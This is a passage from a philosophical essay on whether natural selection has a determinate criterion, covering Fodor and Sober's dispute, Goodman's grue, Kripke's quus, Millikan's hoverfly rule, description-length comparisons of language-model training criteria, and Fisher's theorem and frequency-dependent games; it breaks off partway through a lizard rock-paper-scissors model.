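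Premise 4 is the more interesting one. Fodor grants that psychology and economics have laws that hold only other things being equal. But such a law needs an underlying tendency that interference sometimes hides, and he finds no such tendency here. Being big helps some animals and hinders others. Green skin helps a creature on a green background, unless it hides the creature from mates as well as predators. Fodor says there is "nothing to choose between" the generalizations that big is fitter and that small is fitter, and the world contains vast numbers of both big and small creatures. Besides, selection involves competition between whole creatures rather than single traits, and outside a laboratory nobody holds a creature's other traits constant.

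### Causes without a selector

Sober replied in 2008 that premise 2 leaves out causal facts. The world contains these as well as minds and laws, and they determine whether a trait was selected for. If no statement of the form "there was selection for T" were ever true, then no statement of the form "having T improved survival and reproduction in this population" would be true either. Biologists would be wrong in principle, not just short of evidence, to say that resistance to DDT helped insects survive spraying. Sober regards this as a reductio of the premises.

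Fodor discusses the toy himself, and it makes his position hard to defend. He agrees that the filter sorts for shape and not for colour, but he doubts that a law is responsible, even a very local law about filters of this kind. He writes that "what grounds the counterfactuals in Sober's example is the structure of the mechanism", which is a third option besides minds and laws. If a filter's structure can make it true that green round marbles would have passed, then a circulatory system's structure can presumably make it true that silent hearts would have spread.

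One of Fodor's two replies is that competition is central to Darwinian selection but plays no part in the toy, which would work the same way with a single marble. This is correct, but it doesn't reopen the question about counterfactuals. Even with one marble, and so nothing to select among, whether the marble passed through the holes would still depend on its corners and not its paint. Competition affects how much an advantage matters, and is part of why Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives present, but it doesn't determine which trait confers the advantage.

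His other response is that if the toy is typical, "selection" covers as many different mechanisms as there are filters, predators and diseases, so there can be no general theory of it. He compares such a theory to a theory of getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, cunning, luck and highway robbery, so there is no reason to expect general laws about getting rich.

Sober agrees that instances of selection for a trait have little of substance in common, but he denies that a theory needs a common element. He thinks a theory can instead describe several kinds of circumstance, each sufficient to produce selection for something. His main example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If 20 females and 80 males mate at random and produce 160 young, the average female has 8 offspring and the average male has 2, because each offspring has one mother and one father. A parent that raised ten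 daughters can therefore expect 80 grandchildren, while a parent that raised ten sons can expect 20. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there is selection for producing daughters as long as males outnumber females. A definition of fitness that counts only children misses this advantage, because both parents have ten. The model is not specific to any species, and it supports claims about populations that never existed.

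Sober calls results like Fisher's source laws, because they describe where selection comes from. He adds consequence laws, which describe what follows from fitness differences, whatever their origin. One consequence law concerns altruists, who give up an amount c of their own fitness to raise a partner's by b. They will probably become more common when r > c/b, where r is the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish individual's partner is an altruist. If b is three times c, r must exceed one third. Similarly, in physics, gravity and electricity each have their own source law, and F = ma describes the consequences of both.

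Whether such models are laws is open to dispute. They are mathematical truths once all their assumptions are stated, and Sober treats whether to call them laws as a matter of terminology. The regress doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns whether the process that produced hearts had a criterion other than "whatever survived". If the mechanics of circulation settle that, they do so even if the mechanics of camouflage are entirely different and no theory unites the two.

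### The exchange over *What Darwin Got Wrong*

Fodor returned to the subject with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in a book that drew hostile reviews. Sober's 2010 review used their own example of whisky with ice. To find out which one makes you tipsy, you can drink the whisky without the ice and then the iced water without the whisky. Sober replies that biologists do the same with organisms. One could muffle the sound of a heart while letting the heart pump, or stop the pumping while keeping the sound, and see how the animals fare. When two genes always occur together, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both. These experiments use present-day animals, so a conclusion about the first hearts needs a further inference. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument applies to present selection as much as to past selection.

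In replies written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protest that critics misread them. They call it preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes fitness, or that scientists can discover it. They argue that natural selection can't discover it, since it has no way to run experiments, look inside an organism or ask the builder. It can respond only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which by assumption is the same for both traits.

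This is the best version of the argument, since it does not require anyone to deny ordinary causation, but it misdescribes how selection works. The filter's holes stop each marble that has corners. The correlation between redness and passing appears only when somebody counts the marbles afterwards, and nothing in the filter responds to it. In the same way, an animal lives because its blood carries oxygen to its tissues, and the correlation between thumping and survival had no effect at any stage of the heart's history. Sober grants that two traits that always occur together will spread together, but it doesn't follow that they spread for the same reason.

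Granny also helps Fodor less than she seems to. Suppose that she means to pick zinnias for their scent, but her eye always goes to the orange ones and she persuades herself that they smell best. She picks each zinnia because of its colour, and the pattern would vanish if she shut her eyes. She seems to have selected for orange without knowing it. A breeder's intentions fix her criterion only to the extent that they govern what she picks, so even when a mind is involved, the causal facts determine what was selected for. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini point out that breeding for wool or milk has also produced floppy ears and curly tails, and that we can tell which traits the breeders were after by asking them, but we could also find out by watching which animals they mate.

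A further objection in the replies revives the charge of tautology. If "T was selected for" just means that T causes reproductive success, then it can't explain why T causes reproductive success, any more than being a bachelor explains being an unmarried man. That is correct, but Darwinians are trying to explain why T is common now. Dark wings caused moths to leave more offspring, the offspring inherited dark wings, and as a result most of the moths in the wood are now dark. "Selection for dark wings" names the first step, which is distinct from the result it helps explain. The etiological account needs only this link between past success and present traits, since it claims that hearts are here now because earlier hearts pumped. Sober rejects a related demand for a mechanism connecting a trait's causing success to selection for it, saying that none is possible because the two are the same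 thing.

Sober and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini still disagree about laws. Sober notes that the gravitational pull on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet nobody concludes that gravity is lawless. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity mentions only masses and distances, whereas a law of fitness would have to cover every kind of creature and every kind of environment separately. They may be right, but they also accept that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the mud prevented a cavalry charge, and deny that this requires laws about mud. Sober asks why "hearts spread because they pumped" should require laws if the claim about Waterloo doesn't. He leaves open whether particular causal claims need laws. If they don't, premise 2 is false, and if they do, the laws might be those of chemistry and fluid flow.

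In their replies, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini even state what an answer to the regress requires. Asked whether polar bears are white because white fur hides them in the snow, they say that this is surely part of the story and that tracing such chains of causes is the job of natural history. They deny only that the chains form a theory.

### Which end of the toy is winning?

One of their objections to the toy is stronger. A cook who sieves flour wants the fine grains that fall through, while a prospector who pans for gold wants the large pieces that stay behind. The same sieve therefore selects for smallness or largeness depending on what its user wants. This seems to be the kind of dependence on an observer that a fixed criterion must avoid.

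Sober concedes that when he stipulated in 1984 that "the name of the game" for the toy was to reach the bottom, he could have stipulated the reverse. Either way, the toy sorts by size and not by colour. He thinks the matter is unambiguous for natural selection, because there is selection for traits that enhance survival and reproduction and not for traits that reduce them.

He gives little argument for this, but a physical difference supports him. After the toy has sorted its balls, the ones at the top and the ones at the bottom all still exist, and nothing further happens to either group unless somebody picks one. Organisms that reproduce, unlike those that die childless, leave copies of their traits in the next generation, and the next round of selection acts on those copies. Calling the childless organisms the winners would not change which traits were there to act on. A selection process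 in the sense that matters here needs some fact about what it keeps or copies. Reproduction supplies one, but the toy alone only separates its balls, so it does not quite qualify.

### Rosenberg's acceptance of indeterminacy

In *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, Rosenberg (2012) agrees with Fodor that natural selection can't give mental states a precise content. He concludes that mental states have no precise content, rather than that the theory of natural selection is wrong. He compares Fodor to Einstein, who objected in 1935 that quantum mechanics implied spooky action at a distance. Einstein was right about the implication, and physicists came to accept it.

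His treatment of selection itself is less radical than this suggests. He says that nature contains no selection for traits, only selection against them. The environment is a passive filter that removes whatever falls below a local threshold and lets everything else through. He argues that selection against a trait differs from selection for its absence because some traits are neutral. If a harmful gene sits next to a beneficial one on a chromosome, selection can't remove the harmful gene until the chromosome happens to break between them.

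Yet Rosenberg still distinguishes traits that go together. The iron in hemoglobin lets it carry oxygen in blood and also makes it red. He holds that there would have been selection against a molecule that bound oxygen badly, but not against one that failed to reflect red light. The difference comes from physical chemistry acting on local conditions, with no laws of selection involved. This is Sober's distinction in negative form. The claim that there is selection against molecules that "bind oxygen badly" is also causal, and it becomes false if we replace that phrase with "aren't red". Speaking only of selection against traits makes the process sound less purposeful, but it doesn't remove the need for causes.

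The remaining indeterminacy concerns the frogs, and the debate tends to obscure how they differ from the hearts. Pumping and thumping are two effects of the heart, and an experimenter can stop one and keep the other. Snapping at flies and snapping at small black things need not be two mechanisms. A frog may have a single mechanism, triggered by small dark moving objects, which the two phrases describe differently. No frog with one and not the other ever competed for food. Experiments with pellets would still show that darkness and movement trigger the snap, and that the snap benefits the frog because what it catches is digestible. But once we know both facts, we cannot determine by further experiment which of them identifies the frog's target.

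The choice affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if its target is flies, but has succeeded if its target is small dark moving things. Causation rules out many other candidate targets, such as making a wet slapping noise or surviving. The few remaining descriptions refer to different stages of one causal chain, and Rosenberg is content not to choose among them. An etiological theorist who wants an exact target needs an argument beyond causation for preferring one stage. Contrived properties that have matched the real cause in every case so far pose a separate difficulty.

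### Is selection itself a cause?

The argument so far assumes that "natural selection" names a causal process. Some philosophers have denied this since 2002, when Mohan Matthen and André Ariew made the case in one article and Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew made it in another. *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen 2017) presents the disagreement as one about what the mathematical models of population change describe. On the causal interpretation, the models describe the causes of the change, whereas on the statistical interpretation, they contain parameters that explain, predict and measure the change without identifying its causes. On the statistical view, selection and drift (the part of the change that biologists attribute to chance) are parts of a summary, so we can't divide responsibility for an outcome between them as we would between two forces.

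Walsh, Lewens and Ariew compared a falling feather with a series of coin tosses. Gravity and wind both act on the feather, and together they determine its path. When a coin lands heads six times in ten, each toss has its own physical causes, but no force pulls the series towards five heads and no second force pushes it to six. "Chance of one half" and "deviation from the expected number" describe the series as a whole. They think populations resemble the coin tosses. Animals are born, eat, fall ill and mate, and each of these events has causes, while fitness differences summarize the events.

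Two replies appeal to what happens when an experimenter intervenes. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber argued in 2005 that a variable is a cause if changing it changes the outcome in a systematic way. They used a 1957 experiment in which Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky set up populations of fruit flies, each with two forms of a chromosome in equal numbers. Some populations began with 4,000 flies and others with 20. One form became rarer in all of them, but the small populations ended up differing from each other much more than the large ones did. Changing the size of the founding population, which governs drift, had changed the spread of outcomes. Reisman and Forber made the same argument for selection, since an experimenter can also alter how much a trait matters to survival and observe how the population responds.

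In 2007, Larry Shapiro and Sober added a rule about what such a test should hold constant. A test of whether one thing causes another should hold fixed anything that might cause both, but not the smaller events that make up the supposed cause. Raising the temperature of a gas always changes the speed of some molecules, but that doesn't show that temperature has no effects. Likewise, selection isn't ruled out as a cause just because changing the fitness differences in a population always changes some individual lives.

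A statisticalist can reply that the experiment shows only what they already believed. Changing the number of founders changes which flies are born and which of them mate, and those events change the population. On this view, calling the change an intervention on drift relabels those events without identifying a further cause. The dispute is then about whether a quantity made up of many events can be a cause in addition to the events, a question that also arises for temperature and interest rates. The experiment can't settle it because both sides predict the same results.

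The reply to the triviality objection can leave undecided whether selection is itself a cause. It requires that pumping caused animals to live and reproduce and that thumping did not. Matthen and Ariew grant that traits have such effects, but deny that selection is a further cause acting on the population. Similarly, the difference between the death rates of smokers and non-smokers did not cause any deaths, and it is reasonable to call it a statistical summary. But smoke did cause deaths, and the yellow stains on smokers' fingers did not. Someone who said that the deaths were "due to whatever the dead had in common" would miss this distinction, whether or not death rates are causes.

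If the statisticalists are right, "the process selected for pumping" is shorthand for a fact about a great many animals. A trait can help some of them and harm others. Suppose that in a population of a hundred dark moths, the colour saves twelve from birds and causes four to overheat. On this view, saying that there was selection for dark wings means that the colour had a net benefit of eight moths. The twelve and the four are causal facts about particular moths, each of which depends on what would have happened to that moth had it been pale. The net benefit is calculated from those facts, so it would have been different in a wood with fewer birds. Calculating it also requires choosing which moths and which wood to count, and Lewens has argued that the choice of what to count as a contributor to fitness is arbitrary.

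The stronger claim that natural selection is itself an optimizer, which pushes a population toward a state and brings it back after a disturbance, would need more than this because it is about the population and not just the traits of its members. Dark wings can help each moth that has them even if the population as a whole doesn't tend to increase any quantity.

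## What rules out an artificial criterion that fits the whole history?

Sober's filter sorted marbles by shape, since repainting a marble would not have changed whether it passed. But every marble that has passed so far also had the property of being round if shaken before 2030 and square if shaken afterwards, and every marble that stuck lacked it. No experiment before 2030 can separate this property from roundness, because gluing corners to a marble removes both. And unlike "being a survivor", marbles have this property before they reach the filter. The test that excluded redness and "whatever survived" therefore does not seem to exclude it.

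We can construct the same kind of criterion for hearts. Suppose someone claims that selection favoured hearts that pump until 2030 and stay still afterwards. All our ancestors lived before 2030, so the claim fits the whole history. On the etiological account, a heart still beating in 2031 would then be malfunctioning. If nothing rules out this criterion, selection has not fixed the heart's target, even though causation has ruled out the thumping sound as a candidate.

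### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known property of this kind, called "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally, but the first statement implies that an emerald first examined after t will be blue.

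Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding predicates whose definitions refer to particular times or places, which would rule out "grue" but not "green". But which predicates refer to times or places depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for her "green" would refer to a time. Goodman's own solution appeals to habit. He favors "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

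Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, applied a similar construction to meaning. He defined an operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, so all her past sums agree with quus as well as with addition. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Her past answers do not settle whether what she has always meant by "+" makes 125 the right answer or 5. Any instructions she once gave herself would also need interpreting, and instructions for interpreting those begin a regress. Kripke also rejects an appeal to her dispositions, because what she would answer can differ from what she should answer. People are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

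Goodman's problem is about evidence, but Kripke's would remain even for an observer who knew everything about the speaker. The objection to selection is like Kripke's, because someone who knew the fate of every animal that ever lived could still ask what makes "pumps", and not "pumps until 2030", the criterion by which a heart succeeds or fails.

### The hoverfly's pursuit rule

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Ruth Millikan (1990) answers Kripke by appealing to natural selection. She argues that behind every purpose we put into words there are purposes that nobody has put into words, and that these come from a history of selection. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. It reacts so readily that it also chases pebbles and distant birds. It flies on a course that will intercept its target, rather than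 straight towards it.

Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at a distance of about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at a constant 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these facts, the turn he needs to make depends only on where the image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. Millikan takes the rule from the biologists Collett and Land:

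turn = angle of image − (1/10 × angular velocity of image) ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male fly should turn through 130°. He has a mechanism that makes him conform to this formula, which he does not need to represent. The mechanism spread because conforming brought males and females together.

Suppose that, by chance, no female's image ever crossed a male's retina in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. Every past success then also fits a second rule, which Millikan calls the quoverfly rule. Under this rule, the male follows the formula unless the image is moving in that direction within that range of speeds, in which case he does nothing. If an image appears at 60° and moves in that direction at 505° per second, the hoverfly rule requires a turn of 170.5° and the quoverfly rule requires the male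 to stay where he is. The exception mentions no date or place, so Carnap's suggestion would not exclude the quoverfly rule.

Millikan replies that matching the quoverfly rule does not explain why the ancestors caught females. The rule's exception can be dropped from the explanation without weakening it, so the exception does not help explain their success. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red, or fur-lined in the winter. Selection favoured conformity to the rule that explains the success. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to arithmetic: following the quus rule does not explain why our predecessors survived, so following it is not one of our biological purposes.

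In another version of the example, every normal male has a blind spot for images moving at those speeds, so the quoverfly rule describes what all of them would do. Millikan still holds that a male who rests while such a female goes by is not doing what his mechanism is for, because resting then never helped an ancestor to reproduce. This gives Kripke the standard he asked for, since even a disposition shared by the whole species can fail to meet it.

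However, turning at 505° per second never helped an ancestor either, since none of them could do it, so something else has to extend the rule across the gap. The geometry of pursuit is a better candidate than the flies' nerves, which cannot extend it because they do not respond there. A male who followed the formula at 505° per second would meet the female for the same reason as at 499° or 511°, and a male who rested would miss her. This causal claim gives Millikan's "because" more content than a preference for tidy rules would. The ancestors' success depended on angles, speeds and accelerations, and nothing special happens to these between 500° and 510° per second.

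A target often has to cover cases that no ancestor met. Rats avoid any taste they experienced shortly before falling ill. According to Millikan, a rat that becomes ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no earlier rat had become ill after eating soap and the soap was harmless. The general rule and this rat's experience together fix the new purpose. A trained network's target must extend in the same way to photographs outside its training set. But "avoid tastes that came before an illness, except the taste of soap" would fit the history just as well if no earlier rat had tried soap, so extending the target to new cases is justified only if the reply to the quoverfly rule succeeds.

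### Does "explains" assume natural properties?

Millikan admits that her reply assumes the exception in the quoverfly rule is objectively a complication. Someone could instead take the quoverfly rule as basic and describe the hoverfly rule as an amended version of it. She says that her assumption rests on a distinction between natural properties and artificial, grue-like ones, or, perhaps equivalently, between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. "All pieces of copper conduct electricity" is a law, and we can infer from it what another piece of copper would do. "All men in this room are third sons" might be true, but we could not infer anything from it about the next man to walk in. Millikan thinks she can solve Kripke's problem without also defending this distinction.

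David Lewis gave the distinction between natural and non-natural properties its most influential treatment. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) treats properties as classes of possible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that every set of actual and possible objects therefore has a corresponding property, which an object has just by belonging to the set. Round marbles shaken before 2030 and square marbles shaken later thus share a property, just as round marbles do. A property's existence is then as trivial as K's, and Lewis needs the further distinction to say that some properties are more natural than others. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes how the distinction also became central to his thinking about language in the 1980s. On that approach, "plus" means addition partly because addition is a more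 natural candidate than quus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates the idea by pairing green with grue, addition with quus, and being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish. It also pairs being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules with being a cappuccino, which should worry a theorist of functions because "pumps blood" and "catches females" seem closer to being a cappuccino than to having a charge. Biological criteria are not natural in the strictest sense, so Millikan's reply needs degrees of naturalness that rank pumping above pumping until 2030, even though neither is fundamental.

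If Goodman is right that that ranking comes from entrenchment, it is relative to an observer. A community that had always spoken of grue things might also assign different functions to hearts, so functions would still depend on the observer even if we appealed to selection. Lewis instead treats naturalness as a feature of the world. Experiments on hearts will not decide between these views. A third option is to do without perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) examines versions of Lewis's theory of laws that do this, and tries to extend the strategy to causation and counterfactuals. If it succeeds, a theorist of selection could avoid Lewis's metaphysics, but would still have to check whether whatever replaces natural properties depends on a choice of vocabulary.

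There is also reason to doubt that the artificial criterion is as good as the ordinary one. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's reliance on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies counts against him. The marbles suggest how such an argument might go. Someone who changes only the criterion, and not the steel or glass, has no symmetry to appeal to. The rim of a hole will still block corners in 2031, so "round until 2030, square afterwards" wrongly predicts which marbles will pass.

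To restore the symmetry, he would have to redescribe everything else to match, including rims, corners and what it is for one thing to fit through another. His claim that "square" marbles will pass in 2031 may then just be our prediction that round ones will pass, stated in his vocabulary, in which case he has not proposed a rival criterion. Or he may mean that matter itself will behave differently from 2030. That prediction is coherent, but it casts as much doubt on the conductivity of copper as on the function of the heart.

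Millikan's reply depends on the assumption that some properties or laws are privileged, but every causal explanation depends on a similar assumption. A sceptic may reject it everywhere. But that doubt would apply equally to causal explanations involving copper, so it would not reveal a defect in talk of optimization in particular, as the triviality objection was supposed to do.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

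One might still hope for a measure of simplicity that does not depend on anyone's sense of what is natural. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string y is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

C(y) = min {length of p : p outputs y}

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, extend this idea from strings to tasks. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. No general method can compute this length, so they look for short programs that reach the score and use the lengths of those programs as upper bounds. Complexity also depends on the programming language, but changing languages alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

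For quus, that constant is too large. In Python, "x+y" has 3 characters, or 24 bits at 8 bits per character. "x+y if x<57 and y<57 else 5" has 27 characters, or 216 bits, so addition is simpler by 192 bits. But in a language whose plus sign means quus, "x+y" computes quus and addition takes longer to write. A translator between the two languages could easily need more than 192 bits. The criterion "round until 2030, square afterwards" also differs from the ordinary one by only a clause, so description length is weakest in the cases where it seemed to be needed.

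It might work better against a post-hoc criterion that lists the outcome, because such lists can be enormous. For example, the smaller version of the language model Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Its training used a 16-bit number format, so a list of the final weights would need 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes.

The rival criterion is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. The formula fits on one line of code, which needs 800 bits if it has 100 characters. Even a complete training program of one megabyte would need only 8 million bits, 14,000 times fewer than the weights need.

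But the formula does not contain the training text. The smaller model trained on 6.08 trillion tokens over three stages (5.93 trillion, 100 billion and 50 billion). At 32 bits per token, that text takes up about 195 trillion bits.

| What the description contains | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Loss formula (100 characters) | 800 |
| Training program (assuming 1 megabyte) | 8 million |
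| Final weights | 112 billion |
| Training text | 195 trillion |

The criterion "low loss on this text" is about 1,700 times longer than the list of weights if the text counts towards its length. The post-hoc criterion then does better on the test. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, the factor is roughly 350. Compressing the text would reverse the result only if it shrank to less than 0.02 bits per token, far below what any language model achieves on ordinary text.

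The result is the opposite in fine-tuning, where a trained model continues learning from a smaller set of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention a dataset of school mathematics problems that takes up about 30 million bits and a model with about 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 48 billion bits, 1,600 times as much as the problems. "Low loss on these problems" is therefore much shorter than the list of weights, even though the loss can have the same form in both cases. It would be strange if training had a genuine criterion only when the text was short.

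This suggests that the text should not count towards the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do something similar when they measure how long a program must be if it can take a trained model as input, without counting the model's weights. If the training text isn't counted, the loss takes 800 bits to specify, which is much shorter than the list.

It is reasonable to treat the text this way because a criterion determines which variants do better in given surroundings and does not have to list what those surroundings contain. Expected fitness, for example, does not list the predators, just as "round" does not list the marbles.

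But Ettinger and colleagues chose the second-stage text partly to improve the model's mathematics and programming, so the text is not merely part of the model's surroundings. If all of the text counts as part of the environment, the criterion is only to predict whatever text arrives, and it no longer includes mathematics. Someone has to decide where the criterion ends and the environment begins before counting the bits, and counting them does not test whether that decision was right.

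### A short description with the whole run inside it

Treating the text as free also shortens the description of the artificial criterion "whatever this run outputs". Written as a program, that criterion is the training code together with the random starting values and settings needed to repeat the run exactly. These might need about as many bits as the training program in the table, far fewer than the weights. In biology, "whatever survived" is much shorter than any account of the circulation of the blood. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours one of the criteria it was supposed to exclude.

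The description "whatever this run outputs" is short because it omits the computation needed to apply it. As with K, the run has to be carried out before the description can be applied to a network. For the larger Olmo model, that would take about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. Scoring the same network by its loss only requires running it on some text and averaging the results. Training the smaller model took over a million batches of text, so scoring a network on one batch takes less than a millionth of the computation. Ruling out "whatever this run outputs" therefore requires a further condition, that people can read the criterion and apply it to a candidate without running the whole process.

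The condition has to cover writing the criterion as well as applying it. Otherwise it would allow the list of final weights and the post-hoc loss from the two-parameter example, both of which are quick to apply once the run has produced the numbers. If someone guessed the final weights by luck, the criterion's length would still count against it, because the list takes 112 billion bits to write.

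How readable a criterion is depends on how much of the process one has to run to apply it. A vet can check whether a heart pumps in a few minutes, but estimating how many offspring a dark moth can expect may require watching a generation of moths or having a good model of the local birds. Even a generation is a tiny part of an evolutionary history. These differences in how much one has to run are so large that they depend much less on the choice of computer or observer than the 192-bit difference between addition and quus does.

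Some artificial criteria are short and readable. For example, "low loss until step two million, high loss afterwards" fits every step of the Olmo run, which ended before that step. But an ordinary training program has no instruction to make that switch, and it would have kept lowering the loss if the engineers had let it continue. That counts against the criterion. Natural selection has no program that we can inspect, so a claim about what it would have kept favouring must be based on how the animals and their surroundings work.

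## Does natural selection have an objective function?

Even without a program, natural selection might have an objective function, a single function of the population's state that it tends to increase. If biologists could state such a function without looking at which organisms survived, it would be a strong candidate for the criterion of natural selection, and a much better one than "whatever survived". The obvious function to consider is average fitness.

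### The case for average fitness

Suppose two types of bacteria share a flask, and each type has a constant growth rate. The replicator equation gives the change in each type's share of the population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate, which serves as its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. Types that do better than average gain share, and the others lose it. Multiplying each change in share by the type's fitness and adding up the results gives the change in the average:

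df̄/dt = Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Var(f)

If the types have fitnesses of 3 and 1 and equal shares, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average is rising at a rate of 1. When the fitter type makes up 90 percent of the flask, the average is 2.8 and is rising at a rate of only 0.36. The rise stops at 3, when only the fitter type is left. If someone then adds more of the slower type, the average drops and selection raises it again. Average fitness is a real objective function in this flask, and anyone who knows the growth rates can write it down before the experiment starts.

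In 1930, R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which extends this idea to organisms that reproduce sexually and have many genes. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that average fitness never falls. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

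Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, illustrates the theorem with a gene that has two versions, A₁ and A₂. In his first example, 20 percent of the organisms carry two copies of A₁ and have a fitness of 1.1, 40 percent carry one copy of each version and have a fitness of 1.0, and 40 percent carry two copies of A₂ and have a fitness of 0.9. The average fitness is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0056. With separate generations, by the theorem, average fitness should rise by the variance divided by the average, which is 0.0057. It rises by that amount, to 0.9857.

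Then Grafen raises the fitness of organisms with two copies of A₁ to 1.2. A second copy of A₁ now adds more than the first, so fitness plotted against the number of copies is no longer a straight line. The theorem uses only the additive variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, and gives a rise in average fitness of 0.0114. But average fitness rises by 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.0220 if they fertilize themselves.

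The discrepancy arises because mating redistributes the two versions among the offspring. Even if all the organisms had left equal numbers of offspring, random mating would have lowered the average of any trait with these values, such as height, by 0.004. Grafen argues that nobody should credit selection with a change that would occur without differences in fitness. On his reading, which builds on a 1972 paper by Price, Fisher's theorem was only about the part of the change due to natural selection.

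Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, doubts that the theorem isolates even that part. The theorem holds constant the average effect on fitness of swapping one version of a gene for another. But these effects often depend on how common each version is, which selection changes, so the theorem leaves out some of selection's consequences. Grafen replies that natural selection works without foresight, so we should measure it by current fitnesses and not by how it will alter later ones.

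They disagree about what to call the partial change, but average fitness isn't an objective function on either view. Suppose food limits a population to a fixed size. If fitness is the number of surviving offspring relative to the average, its mean is 1 in every generation. Selection still contributes a positive change to the mean, but crowding cancels it. Price was disappointed by this "shifting standard" and hoped for a theorem about fitness on a fixed scale. Grafen, the theorem's most committed defender, thinks that hope was mistaken, because a new competitor or disease changes what counts as good design. He grants that this makes fitness unsuitable as a Lyapunov function (a fixed function of a system's state that only ever moves one way), so he doesn't claim that the theorem supplies the fixed function we were looking for.

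### When fitness depends on what others do

In the flask, a type's fitness was the same whatever the other bacteria were doing. Animals that compete with each other are rarely in that position. In the hawk-dove game, a standard model of fighting over resources, hawks escalate every contest, while doves share with other doves and retreat from hawks. In Grafen's version, every animal has a baseline of 5 offspring, winning a resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight costs 5. If p is the share of hawks, the expected numbers of offspring are:

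hawk: 7.5 − 3.75p
dove: 6.25 − 1.25p

In a population of doves, each bird has 6.25 offspring. A lone hawk has 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, at which point hawks and doves each have 5.625. Selection has lowered the average number of offspring by a tenth, without any contribution from mutation, chance or a worsening climate.

This process has an objective function of a kind, because the distance between the share of hawks and one half shrinks steadily. The function isn't post hoc, since we can calculate the one half from the payoffs. But it isn't fitness, and a fight with different payoffs would have a different function.

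With three strategies, even this kind of function can fail to exist. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Tough Little Birds' *Featured paper* (2012) describes the orange males as highly aggressive defenders of large territories and the blue males as less aggressive defenders of smaller ones. The yellow males look like females, so they can sneak matings in other males' territories. Barry Sinervo, a biologist at UCSC, studied a population near Los Banos, California, for over twenty years. According to UCSC, orange males can take territory from blue males, blue males beat yellow males by guarding their mates, and yellow males beat orange males, whose territories are too large to watch. Each colour therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

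In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, Sinervo and Lively (1996) estimated the payoffs from field data and put them into a model, which predicted that the frequencies of the colours would oscillate. The frequencies they recorded in the field over six years did oscillate. Each colour could invade a population of the colour it beats when rare, but became vulnerable to the third colour once common. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) identified the genetic basis of the difference in colour.

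A simplified model shows what happens to average fitness in such a game. Let o, b and y be the shares of orange, blue and yellow males. Suppose a male gains 1 from meeting the colour he beats and loses 1 from meeting the colour that beats him:

f_o = b − y
f_b = y − o
f_y = o − b

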